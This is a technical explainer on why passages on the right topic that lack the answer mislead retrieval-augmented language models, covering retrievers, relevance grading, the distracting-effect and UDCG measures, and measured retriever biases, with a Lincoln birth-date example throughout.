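# Distracting passages in retrieval-augmented generation: why text on the right topic that lacks the answer causes errors, and how to filter it

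## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what a distracting passage is

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model that has access to a document collection. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds the best of them to the model's prompt (the text the model takes as input). The model then writes an answer from them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which paired a passage retriever with a text-generating model. RAG lets a model use information that was not in its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to such knowledge.

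The search step often returns passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. Researchers call these distracting passages, or distractors, because they can lead the model to a wrong answer, even when the prompt also includes a passage with the answer.

### From a question to a prompt

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a distractor with the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" The answer is February 12, 1809. The distractor is a sentence about Lincoln's eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, who was born on August 1, 1843.

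Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into passages, or chunks. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) used windows of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 25 tokens of overlap between neighbours. Splitting text into fixed windows is fast, but it can cut a text mid-thought, so a sentence beginning "He was born on" may end up in a different chunk from the name that "He" refers to.

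The retriever then scores every passage against the question. The older method, BM25, scores a passage higher the more often it contains the question's words. Rare words count for more than common ones, and a correction stops long passages from scoring higher just because of their length. Word order doesn't affect the score. The sentence about Robert scores well because it contains "Abraham", "born" and two uses of "Lincoln". If a biography of his father opens with the name and puts the dates in brackets, that sentence doesn't contain "born".

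BM25 struggles when a question and a passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, where the passage with the answer has the word "villain". Embedding retrievers (also called dense retrievers) get around this by turning each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In their system each list has 768 numbers, and the score of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the dot product of the two lists:

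sim(*q*, *p*) = E_Q(*q*) · E_P(*p*)

E_Q and E_P are neural networks that encode the question and the passage. A passage's embedding doesn't depend on the question, so the method is fast: the system computes all 21 million passage embeddings in advance and encodes only the question when it comes in. However, the encoder has to compress each passage without knowing the question, and the embedding has to retain details such as *which* Lincoln the date belongs to.

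Training moves a question's embedding towards a passage that answers it and away from passages that don't. The best model of Karpukhin and colleagues was trained to move questions away from passages that answered other questions, and from one passage per question that BM25 had ranked highly although it lacked the answer. Researchers call a highly ranked passage without the answer a hard negative when training a retriever, and it is much the same thing as a distractor. Many systems now run BM25 and an embedding retriever together and merge the two rankings, because the two methods fail in different cases, as Tang and colleagues note.

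A reranker can then reorder the results. It is usually a cross-encoder, which takes the question and one passage as a single input and scores the pair. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) credits this method with better precision than comparing embeddings. A cross-encoder is far too slow to run on millions of passages, so it scores only the retriever's best candidates. The system then puts the top few in the prompt, and their number is called *k*.

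The pipeline in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ends by pasting five chunks into a short template with a one-line instruction to answer from the context, and sending the result to OpenAI's GPT-5. The language model that writes the answer is called the generator. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used a stricter template in *The Power of Noise*. The model must extract an answer of at most five tokens from one of the documents, or output a fixed code if none of them contains the answer. Declining to answer in this way is called abstention. Neither template indicates which passage contains the answer, or whether any does.

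In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues stress that these systems have the same stages as a fixed pipeline and differ only in what controls them. The search results, including any distractors, still end up in the model's input.

### Four kinds of passage

Cuconasu and colleagues sort passages into four types, which the Lincoln question can illustrate.

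| Type | Definition | A passage for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The passage that the dataset marks as the source of the answer | The opening of a biography, with his name and the dates of his life |
| Other answer-bearing | Also contains the answer, but without the mark | A description of the Lincoln's Birthday holiday, which mentions February 12, 1809 |
| Distracting | Related to the question, without its answer | The sentence giving Robert Todd Lincoln's birth date |
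| Random | Drawn from the collection without regard to the question | A list of Android versions and their release dates |

The top two rows are separate only because of how the passages were labelled. The holiday passage would help a reader just as much as the biography, so an experiment that treats every unmarked passage as a distractor will misclassify it.

In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the question is what colour Napoleon's horse was, and the distracting passage describes the horse of his first wife, Joséphine. Like the Robert sentence, it gives the right kind of answer for the wrong individual. Not every distractor does this, because a passage only has to be related to the question and lack the answer to count as one. Distractors also differ a good deal in how much harm they do. The Robert sentence is probably a mild one, because it is an example of the "related topic"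 category. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write passages of this and other kinds, and the "related topic" passages misled models less on average than the others.

Two other problems look similar and have literatures of their own. One is the passage that states a falsehood as fact, for instance that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1812. Such a passage *does* answer the question, wrongly, and a model that repeats the date has understood the text perfectly well. Work on "knowledge conflicts", such as *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), deals with passages that contradict what a model learned in training. The other is the passage that an attacker has planted in the collection to produce a particular answer, which security research such as *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) covers. The Robert sentence is true, and nobody wrote it to deceive. The subject here is honest text that answers a different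 question. (The border does blur in places. Some of the generated distractors in Amiraz and colleagues' study mention a wrong answer only to deny it.)

### How the experiments keep score

Most of the experiments use Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries for which annotators marked the answers in Wikipedia articles.

Two standard measures of a retriever's results are recall at *k*, the share of all the passages in the collection containing the answer that appear in the top *k*, and precision at *k*, the share of the top *k* passages that contain the answer. True recall is hard to measure because nobody has checked 21 million passages against every question, so papers tend to report the share of questions for which at least one of the top *k* passages contains the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues call this top-*k* accuracy. Others, including *Hybrid and Collaborative Passage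 Reranking* (2023), write it as "R@k", which is easy to mistake for recall.

Top-k accuracy doesn't measure how many distractors a retriever returns, because it counts a search as a success if even one of the top k passages contains the answer. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever reached a top-20 accuracy of 78.4%, against 59.1% for BM25, but the other nineteen passages in a successful search could all have been distractors. Suppose the top five passages for the Lincoln question are the biography and four passages about his relatives. Top-5 accuracy counts that as a full success, although precision at 5 is only 20%. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) found that retrievers with similar top-20 accuracy differed in precision at 20.

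The generator's baseline is closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly without any passages. For the four small models that Cuconasu and colleagues tested, this was between 4.9% and 12.1%. One of them, Llama 2, went from 11.2% closed-book to 56.4% with only the gold passage in the prompt, so most of its correct answers depended on the passage. The effect of passages is harder to judge when a model has memorised the answer, such as Lincoln's birthday. The model might answer correctly without using any passage, or a distractor might lead it to replace a correct answer it would have given unaided.

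Most studies count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer as a string of characters. Amiraz and colleagues do this, so "George Washington" passes when the reference is "Washington". The test is easy to run and reproduce, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones.

Checking whether the output contains the reference answer can be too strict. Cuconasu and colleagues concede that "Roosevelt" is marked wrong when the reference is "President Roosevelt". Dates are worse. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference "8 September 2010" doesn't match an output containing "September 8, 2010". Similarly, "12 February 1809" could be marked wrong as Lincoln's birth date if the reference puts the month first. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) had people judge the answers of several systems.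 It found that accuracy was severely underestimated by exact match, a stricter test that compares the whole answer with the reference, and that most failures under this test came from differences in wording.

The containment rule can also be too lenient, because an output that lists both Robert's birthday and Abraham's contains the right string. The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* used a component trained with this rule to choose between candidate answers, and the component tended to select long answers that named several candidates. Under a stricter rule, the system's score on one benchmark fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of the simpler systems it was compared with changed by a few points.

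Answer length can distort exact-match scores in experiments on distractors. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) scored 171,228 answers both by exact match and with a language model as judge, and the judge accepted 32.0% of them without a verbatim match. Exact-match scores also gradually fell as the number of passages grew, because the answers got longer, not worse. So if exact match falls when a study adds distractors, part of the drop may come from longer answers. The containment test is less sensitive to answer length. When a study compares the same model with and without a distractor, much of the effect of the test's strictness cancels out, provided the distractor doesn't also change how the model phrases its answers.

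### Why a useless passage should do any harm

Someone who looked up Lincoln's birthday and got a result about Robert would see within a second or so that it was the wrong Lincoln and move on. Why doesn't a language model also skip the passage, especially when the biography is in the same prompt?

Amiraz and colleagues give an example in which the distractor came from an ordinary search. The question is when *One Piece*, a Japanese animated series, first aired on the American channel Cartoon Network. The gold passage contains the answer, April 2005. A retriever and a reranker also selected another passage about the series, which mentions that episodes dubbed by the company Funimation ran on Cartoon Network from September 29, 2007. With both passages in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, answered September 29, 2007. It answered correctly when a weaker distractor replaced the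 Funimation passage.

This is one hand-picked example from a small model, so it shows that the error happens but not how often. The passage is harder to rule out than the one about Robert because it has the right series, the right channel and a date, and only the word "first" in the question excludes it. A person reading in a hurry might well have made the same mistake. The two *One Piece* passages are about equally relevant by topic, but only one answers the question.

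## Defining and scoring relevance: on the topic, answering the question, useful to the model

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has separated being on the right topic from answering the question since at least 1971. In that year William Cooper proposed a strict definition called logical relevance. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval*, gives it in symbols. A sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* (or to its negation) if *s* belongs to some set of sentences *M* for which

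*M* ⊨ *r* and *M* − {*s*} ⊭ *r*

In words, the set implies *r*, but no longer does if you remove *s*. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is. Suppose someone asks whether Lincoln was born in Kentucky, and the collection contains the sentences "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm" and "Sinking Spring Farm is in Kentucky". Together they imply that he was, but neither does alone, so both are relevant. The sentence about Robert's birth date is not needed for any such proof.

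Applying this definition requires translating every question and document into formal logic. The definition also leaves out what the reader already knows. In 1973, Patrick Wilson tried to improve on it with "situational relevance", which depends on a person's situation, goals and existing "stock of information". His definition allows probable inferences as well as certain ones. In the same year, Cooper suggested replacing topical relevance with utility, meaning how useful a text is to its reader. A biography of Lincoln is on the right topic for a historian who asks when Lincoln was born, but it has little utility if the historian already knows the date.

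Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, concluded that such proposals had not replaced relevance as the field's central concept, but had established utility as a separate kind of relevance. His 1975 review had identified eight views of relevance. By 1996 he distinguished five kinds: the match a system computes, topical relevance (which he also calls "aboutness"), fit with what a person knows, usefulness for a task, and fit with a person's motives.

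Search research mostly continued to optimise topical relevance. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because annotators can label topics fairly easily, whereas utility depends on circumstances that a search engine can't observe. In RAG the reader is a language model, so researchers can measure utility by running it with and without a passage.

### The grade "related"

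The standard grading scale for passages has a separate grade for distractors. It comes from the Deep Learning track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations for which the US standards institute NIST provides the human judges. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, give four grades, and *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) has the same ones. The Lincoln passages would probably get these:

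| Grade | Definition | A passage for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | Devoted to the question, with the exact answer | The opening of the biography |
| 2, highly relevant | Has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material | The description of the Lincoln's Birthday holiday |
| 1, related | "seems related to the query but does not answer it" | The sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln |
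| 0, irrelevant | Nothing to do with the question | The list of Android versions |

Some measures need a yes-or-no relevance judgment, and for these the track counts grade 1 ("related") as irrelevant when systems rank passages but as relevant when they rank whole documents. A document's grade is the highest grade of any judged passage in it, so a biography of Robert Todd Lincoln with nothing better than the sentence in the table would count as relevant to a question it doesn't answer. That may suit a person who wants something to browse, but it's a poor way to choose text for a prompt.

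The word "relevant" is also used inconsistently. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes an experiment in which a language model regraded passages from the 2021 track. The prompt renamed the "Related" grade "Relevant", partly because the model sometimes returned "Relevant" unprompted. *LLMJudge* (2024), a challenge in which participants had language models grade passages from the 2023 track, kept the name "Related". A dataset's "relevant" passages may therefore include distractors, depending on which naming convention it follows.

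### When the answer is spread over several passages

The TREC scale grades one passage at a time. If the two sentences about Sinking Spring Farm were in separate passages, a judge would have to give each a 1 for the Kentucky question, although a reader with both could answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a property of all the retrieved text taken together. A question has sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in that text. The reader may combine facts from the text but may not supply missing ones. In the paper's example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't sufficient to say where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the text also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

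This is close to Cooper's idea, with "plausible" in place of strict implication. But in logic, adding a sentence to a set never cancels what the set already implied, whereas Joren and colleagues count contradictory context as insufficient. A passage dating Lincoln's birth to 1812 could therefore make the context insufficient even if it also contains the biography. The sentence about Robert couldn't do that, because it doesn't contradict anything.

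The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. But this also means that sufficient context can be wrong, as it would be if the 1812 passage were the only one in the prompt.

### Deciding which passages contain the answer

Experiments on distractors require a way to identify passages that lack the answer. The simplest test is whether a passage contains the reference answer as a string. This test can wrongly accept a passage. Charles Darwin was born on the same day as Lincoln, so a passage about Darwin's birth that contains "February 12, 1809" passes when the question is when Lincoln was born. The test can also wrongly reject a passage, such as a Lincoln biography that gives the date as "12 February 1809".

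An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. Amiraz and colleagues use one with the passage as the premise and "the answer to [question] is [answer]" as the conclusion. It should reject the Darwin passage and accept the reordered date, though it can miss implications that take more than one or two steps of reasoning. As a precaution, Amiraz and colleagues exclude a passage from their distractors if it passes either the string test or the entailment test.

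People can judge meaning better than a string test, but they can't read a whole collection. For MS MARCO, a large dataset of Bing search questions, crowd workers saw at most ten passages per question and marked the ones they used to write their answers. Craswell and colleagues call the resulting labels "highly incomplete" and warn against assuming that a marked passage is the best answer. After the TREC Deep Learning track's passage collection grew nearly sixteenfold in 2021, NIST judges used up their budget before they had found a reasonably complete set of relevant passages. People also apply the standard inconsistently. Mizzaro cites experiments from the 1960s in which relevance judgements varied with factors such as a document's style and difficulty.

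Researchers now often use a language model to judge relevance. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a question, the acceptable answers and a passage, and asked it whether the passage directly supported one of the answers. They repeated this with Llama-3.3-70B on 1,500 passages. The two models' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, although two models can make the same mistakes.

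Joren and colleagues compared three of these approaches with human labels. They used 115 questions with contexts and deliberately made the test set hard by including text closely related to the question. In the table, precision is the share of contexts the method classified as sufficient that really were, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the method found.

| Method | Needs a reference answer | Precision | Recall |
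|---|---|---|---|
| Answer string | Yes | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in the prompt | No | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The string test missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts, roughly the same share as the more sophisticated entailment model. Part of the gap between these methods and Gemini comes from how sufficiency is defined. If two people share the name in a question, and the context describes a different one from the reference answer, the context can be sufficient without supporting that answer. Of these methods, only Gemini can label that case correctly. The sample is also small, so each case changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and the labels apply to whole contexts, not single passages.

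All these methods leave some unlabelled answers, passages that contain the answer but count as distractors. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found many while looking for passages that improved a model's answers. When they read those that human annotators hadn't marked, most were useful for answering the question. They suggest the annotators had never seen these passages. An earlier round of extra annotation on Natural Questions had raised the average number of source pages per question from 1 to 1.57.

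If some of the "distractors" that an experiment adds to a prompt contain the answer, they will help the model, and the experiment will underestimate the harm from real distractors. This bias is probably worst for the passages that a retriever ranks highest, since they are the most likely to contain the answer.

### Utility for a particular model

Even a correctly labelled answer-bearing passage may not improve a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues define the utility of a passage *d* for a model *L* on a question *q* as

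u(*d*; *L*, *q*) = Acc(*L*(*q*, *d*)) − Acc(*L*(*q*, ∅))

Here *L*(*q*, *d*) is the model's answer with the passage in the prompt, *L*(*q*, ∅) is its closed-book answer, and Acc is 1 if the answer contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Utility is therefore 1, 0 or −1. It is positive only if the model lacks the answer, the passage supplies it, and the model can use the passage. This measure closely resembles Wilson's situational relevance, with the model's training as the "stock of information".

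The biography has a utility of 0 for any model that already gives Lincoln's birthday correctly without it. The passage about Robert has a utility of −1 if it causes such a model to answer August 1, 1843. If the model would have abstained without the passage, the utility is 0, because abstaining and giving Robert's birth date both score 0, although most users would much prefer the abstention. Utility can be negative only on questions that the model answers correctly without a passage. These made up 25% to 36% of Natural Questions for the four Qwen3 and Llama models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

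On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, only about half of the passages human annotators marked as gold had positive utility for a given model. Some of the rest were redundant because the model could already answer the question without them, and others may have been hard for the model to process. The gold passages that helped had lower perplexity than the ones that didn't, meaning their wording was more predictable to the model.

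Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.2% of Natural Questions correctly without passages, 58.1% with the top 20 search results and 70.5% with the human-labeled gold passages. With passages chosen for their positive utility to this model, it answered 80.3% correctly. This last figure is an upper bound, since the researchers selected the passages by checking whether Llama answered correctly with them.

Models also did worse with passages selected for another model than with the human gold passages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that utility doesn't transfer between models. This result follows partly from the definition of utility. If one model already knows an answer, no passage can have positive utility for it on that question, so its selection contains no passages to help a second model that doesn't know the answer.

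Utility and the TREC grades both score each passage separately. Either farm passage alone might have zero utility for the Kentucky question, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses passages that only help in combination. They also note that a passage can be valuable without changing the answer, for instance by giving the user a source to check.

### The distracting effect

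Amiraz and colleagues wanted a measure of how strongly a non-answering passage tempts a model to answer. They put the question *q* and one such passage *p* in a prompt, with instructions to answer only from the passage and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

DE_q(*p*) = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

where the last term is the probability that the model abstains. A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly recognises that the passage doesn't answer the question. A score near 1 means that it almost certainly answers anyway. In practice, they read off only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to generate any text and the measurement is cheap. Unlike utility, the distracting effect does register a switch from abstaining to a wrong answer.

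However, a high score doesn't show that the passage misled the model. A model that remembers Lincoln's birthday might disregard the instruction and correctly answer "February 12, 1809" when given Robert's passage, and the passage's distracting effect would still be close to 1. A similar error occurs when a passage contains the answer but isn't labelled as containing it, because a model that correctly reads the date from it is scored as badly distracted.

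Amiraz and colleagues respond to the point about memory by explaining that they use the score to rank passages for the same question. They argue that if a model tends to answer that question from memory, the scores of all the passages should rise by about the same amount, so their order should not change. That seems reasonable, although a passage close to the question could also make the model more likely to recall the answer.

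The reply doesn't cover every use they make of the score. They call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2, and they apply the same cut-offs to every question. If the model knows an answer by heart, every passage for that question could count as hard. Still, hard distractors lowered accuracy more than weak ones when placed next to the gold passage. There would be no reason for that difference if high scores came only from models remembering correct answers.

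Amiraz and colleagues computed the score with seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the models ranked passages in very similar orders. They argue that the distracting effect is mostly a property of the passage rather than the model. For example, the *One Piece* passage about the Funimation episodes scored 1.0 on all seven.

Some passages score very differently depending on the model. For example, one question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage that Claude wrote for the experiment says it is a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage scored 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B.

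Two models' scores can have a high rank correlation despite such gaps, because the models can put passages in the same order while one of them, like Falcon-3-3B, scores nearly everything higher. Amiraz and colleagues found that Falcon-3-3B often ignores the instruction to abstain, whatever the passage, so its score of 1.0 partly reflects how badly it follows instructions. Poor instruction-following can't fully explain the score for this passage, because Qwen-2.5-3B also scored it at 1.0 but gave a milder passage on the same question a score of 0. The order of passages may depend largely on the text, but whether a passage is dangerous for a particular system has to be measured on that system's model.

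### A retrieval metric that counts distractors

The usual metrics for search results take no account of any of this. One of the most common is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It adds up the relevance grades of the results, giving less weight to lower positions:

DCG = Σ rel_i / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here rel_i is the grade of the result at position *i*. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG. With yes-or-no labels, every distractor adds zero to the score, however misleading it is. Entering the four TREC grades directly into the formula would even give a distractor a point for being "related". The formula discounts lower positions because people read from the top and stop at some point, whereas a language model takes in the whole list.

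Trappolini and colleagues propose a replacement, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). They give each passage a score between −1 and 1. Its size is the probability that the model answers when the prompt contains only that passage, and its sign is positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it doesn't. For a distractor, the score is therefore the distracting effect with a minus sign. (They call this score utility as well, but it involves no comparison with the closed-book answer.) For *k* passages,

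UDCG = σ( (1/*k*) Σ u_i⁺ + (γ/*k*) Σ u_i⁻ )

where u_i⁺ stands for the positive scores, u_i⁻ for the negative ones, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The constant γ sets the weight of distractors, and Trappolini and colleagues use 1/3.

For example, a list of five passages might include one that contains the answer and has a score of 0.9. If the other four are weak distractors, each with a distracting effect of 0.1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.9/5 − (1/3)(0.4/5) ≈ 0.153, and UDCG is about 0.54. If they are hard distractors, each with a distracting effect of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and UDCG is about 0.49. With yes-or-no labels, nDCG is the same for both lists. It is 1 if the passage with the answer comes first and 0.5 if it comes third. But in a test of six models with prompts of this kind, accuracy was 5 to 9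 points lower with hard distractors than with weak ones.

(The gap between 0.54 and 0.49 looks small because the formula can't produce values below about 0.42 or above about 0.73 when γ is 1/3. The metric is for ranking lists, so the order matters more than the size of the gap.)

To test the metric, Trappolini and colleagues built ten prompts for each question, each with five passages drawn at random from the top 25 search results. They ranked the prompts by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and measured how well each metric reproduced this ranking. They used six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and five question-answering datasets, one of them biomedical.

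UDCG did better than nDCG in every combination of model and dataset. The paper reports an improvement in correlation of up to 36%, and in one place gives 36% as the average. Its published correlations show a smaller average gain of about 18%, from 0.54 for nDCG to 0.64 for UDCG. The gains varied a lot. For Qwen-2.5-7B on NoMIRACL, the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.56, but for Llama-3.1-8B on the biomedical questions it rose only from 0.70 to 0.72.

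Penalizing distractors accounts for a little under a third of UDCG's improvement over nDCG on Natural Questions. The average correlation across the six models was 0.52 for nDCG and 0.55 for plain precision, which ignores the order of the passages. Replacing precision's yes-or-no labels with graded scores for passages that contain the answer raised the correlation to 0.58, and adding a penalty for distractors raised it to 0.61. A version of UDCG that learned a separate weight for every position in the prompt did no better overall than the simple formula.

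The signed scores reduced wrong answers more than they increased correct ones. Trappolini and colleagues picked the best five of 25 passages for each question, once by yes-or-no relevance (with the retriever's score to break ties) and once by signed score. With the signed scores, Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, while its correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the model abstaining more often. These results are a best case for a filter, because both selections used labels from a judge that had seen the reference answers.

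The test conditions also favour UDCG somewhat. The same prompt produces the passage scores and the final answers, and it tells the model to abstain if the passages don't contain the answer. A correct answer from memory doesn't count as correct. If a system lets its model answer from memory, the outcomes to predict would be different, and the correlation could be lower. UDCG also requires the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used with commercial models that return only text.

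## Measurements of what retrievers put in the prompt

Embedding retrievers give many distractors high scores because their training mostly teaches them to tell topics apart. Distinguishing a passage that contains the answer from one on the same topic that lacks it is harder, and most training passages don't require it.

### What the training rewards

The usual method is contrastive learning. Each training example has a question *q*, a passage *p*⁺ that answers it, and *n* "negative" passages *p*₁⁻, …, *p*ₙ⁻ that are supposed not to. Karpukhin and colleagues minimise the loss

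L = −log [ e^sim(*q*, *p*⁺) / ( e^sim(*q*, *p*⁺) + Σⱼ e^sim(*q*, *p*ⱼ⁻) ) ]

The loss depends only on the passages in the training example, and it approaches 0 as the answering passage's score rises further above all the others. Suppose the question is when Lincoln was born, the biography scores 10, and the negatives are 127 passages about unrelated things, each with a score of 0. The loss is about 0.006, so training changes the encoder very little, even if the encoder would also give the sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln a 10. If that sentence is one of the negatives, the loss is about 0.70, and training lowers the sentence's score.

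This is why retrievers are trained with hard negatives. But a large collection can have hundreds of near misses for a question, and the training example may include only one. Choosing harder negatives is also risky because some contain unlabelled answers, and training on those teaches the encoder to avoid correct passages. Amiraz and colleagues describe methods that reduce this risk by discarding candidates that score above a threshold, but such a threshold would also discard the most convincing true distractors.

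To see how a distractor can then outrank the answer, suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a text is about the Lincoln family, about birth, and about anything else. Many retrievers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

| Text | Lincoln family | Birth | Other matter | Cosine with the question |
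|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Sentence about Robert's birth | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 / (√2 × √2.04) ≈ 0.99 |
| Long biography with the answer | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 / (√2 × √2.16) ≈ 0.67 |

The wrong passage scores much higher than the biography because the biography also covers Lincoln's law practice and presidency, and his birth is a small part of it. Splitting the biography into shorter passages would help, but even its opening sentence would look nearly the same as the one about Robert, because none of the three axes represents *whose* birth the text is about.

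This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which is enough to represent the difference between father and son, but only tests can show whether they do so reliably.

### Direct tests of embedding models

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, compared the scores retrievers gave to matched pairs of documents. They built the documents from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns the first two parts into a question, "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the third part is the answer. Because the annotations show which sentences mention the subject and which also contain the answer, the researchers could assemble documents sentence by sentence. Each test used 250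 questions.

One test compared two versions of a document, one opening with the sentence that contained the answer and the other with a different sentence about the same subject. Two Dragon retrievers were the best at scoring the version with the answer higher. Contriever, which is trained without labelled questions, tended to score the version without the answer higher. Its training treats segments of the same document as matches and other texts as negatives, so the model is never required to distinguish an answer from other text on the topic.

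Other tests kept the answer in both documents and varied something that shouldn't matter. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the answer near the start, spelled the subject's name as the question did, or repeated the name. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that length matters because the retriever compresses the whole document into one embedding, where unrelated sentences dilute the useful one. The biography in the toy example has the same problem. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) lists more such biases from earlier research, including one toward formal writing and possibly one toward predictable wording.

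Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these cues. They wrote a "foil" consisting of the subject's name twice and a sentence about the subject that lacked the answer. The competing document contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. For the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil mentioned the game's mixed reviews, while the sentence naming Ubisoft appeared between descriptions of a town in Nigeria. Each of the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer above the foil in fewer than 10% of cases. The rate was 1.2% for Dragon+ and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight.

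Real collections are unlikely to contain many documents like these, so the test shows that surface cues can outweigh the answer, but not how often they do. In an ordinary search of 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, Dragon+ had a recall at 10 of 0.74.

The researchers also gave the documents to GPT-4o, which answered 93.6% of the questions correctly from the document with the answer. With the foil, it was slightly less accurate than with no document, partly because it sometimes abstained. Most of the harm in this case came from the foil taking the place of the document with the answer, so a distractor can lower accuracy even when it doesn't mislead the generator.

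At least one of these biases depends on the training data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) moved the relevant text to ten different places within the same document. Similarity to the question peaked when the text was in the same part of the document as in the fine-tuning data, whether that was near the start or near the end. Training on an even spread of positions made the scores vary much less with position, for both ModernBERT-base and the newer Qwen3-0.6B.

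Recent embedding models do respond to answers, but this can raise the scores of distracting passages. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers, from Karpukhin and colleagues' model to Qwen3-Embedding. Passages scored higher when they named an answer to which the retriever's network assigned a higher probability, even if they stated a different relation from the one in the question. For example, when asked which state Lincoln was born in, such a retriever might give a high score to a passage about his losing Kentucky in the 1860 election.

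### Distractors by rank, before and after reranking

Amiraz and colleagues used the embedding retriever E5 to retrieve Wikipedia passages for 4,700 questions from four datasets. They set aside the passages that contained the answer and computed the distracting effect of the rest, which is the probability that a model answers from a passage when it should abstain. The average distracting effect was highest at the top of the list and fell further down. When a reranker reordered the top 20 passages, the average in the first five places went up. All seven generators that they tested showed similar trends.

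A better ranker can reduce the total amount of distraction but leave distractors at the top that are worse on average. This is a selection effect, because a passage without the answer is more likely to survive a good ranker if it closely resembles one with the answer. Suppose a collection has 100 passages about the Lincolns that don't answer the question, and ten of them are lookalikes that give a similar name and a date of birth. A crude ranker lets through five lookalikes and 18 of the other 90 passages. A better one lets through four lookalikes and two others. The number of distractors falls from 23 to six, but the share of lookalikes rises from 22% to 67%.

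Amiraz and colleagues also built a retriever to find distractors. They subtracted the embedding of the correct answer from the embedding of the question, so that the search would return passages related to the question but not to its answer. These passages were less distracting than the ones from ordinary search. This fits the selection explanation, because subtracting the embedding of "February 12, 1809" probably also lowers the ranking of passages with other dates, which are the ones that look most like answers.

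Ordinary search with reranking was surprisingly good at finding misleading text. For about 52% of the questions, it found a passage at least as distracting as any from the other methods, which included asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write distracting passages.

Unlabelled answers could explain part of the trend by rank, because they are probably most common near the top. The sample also excludes questions for which the search found no passage with the answer.

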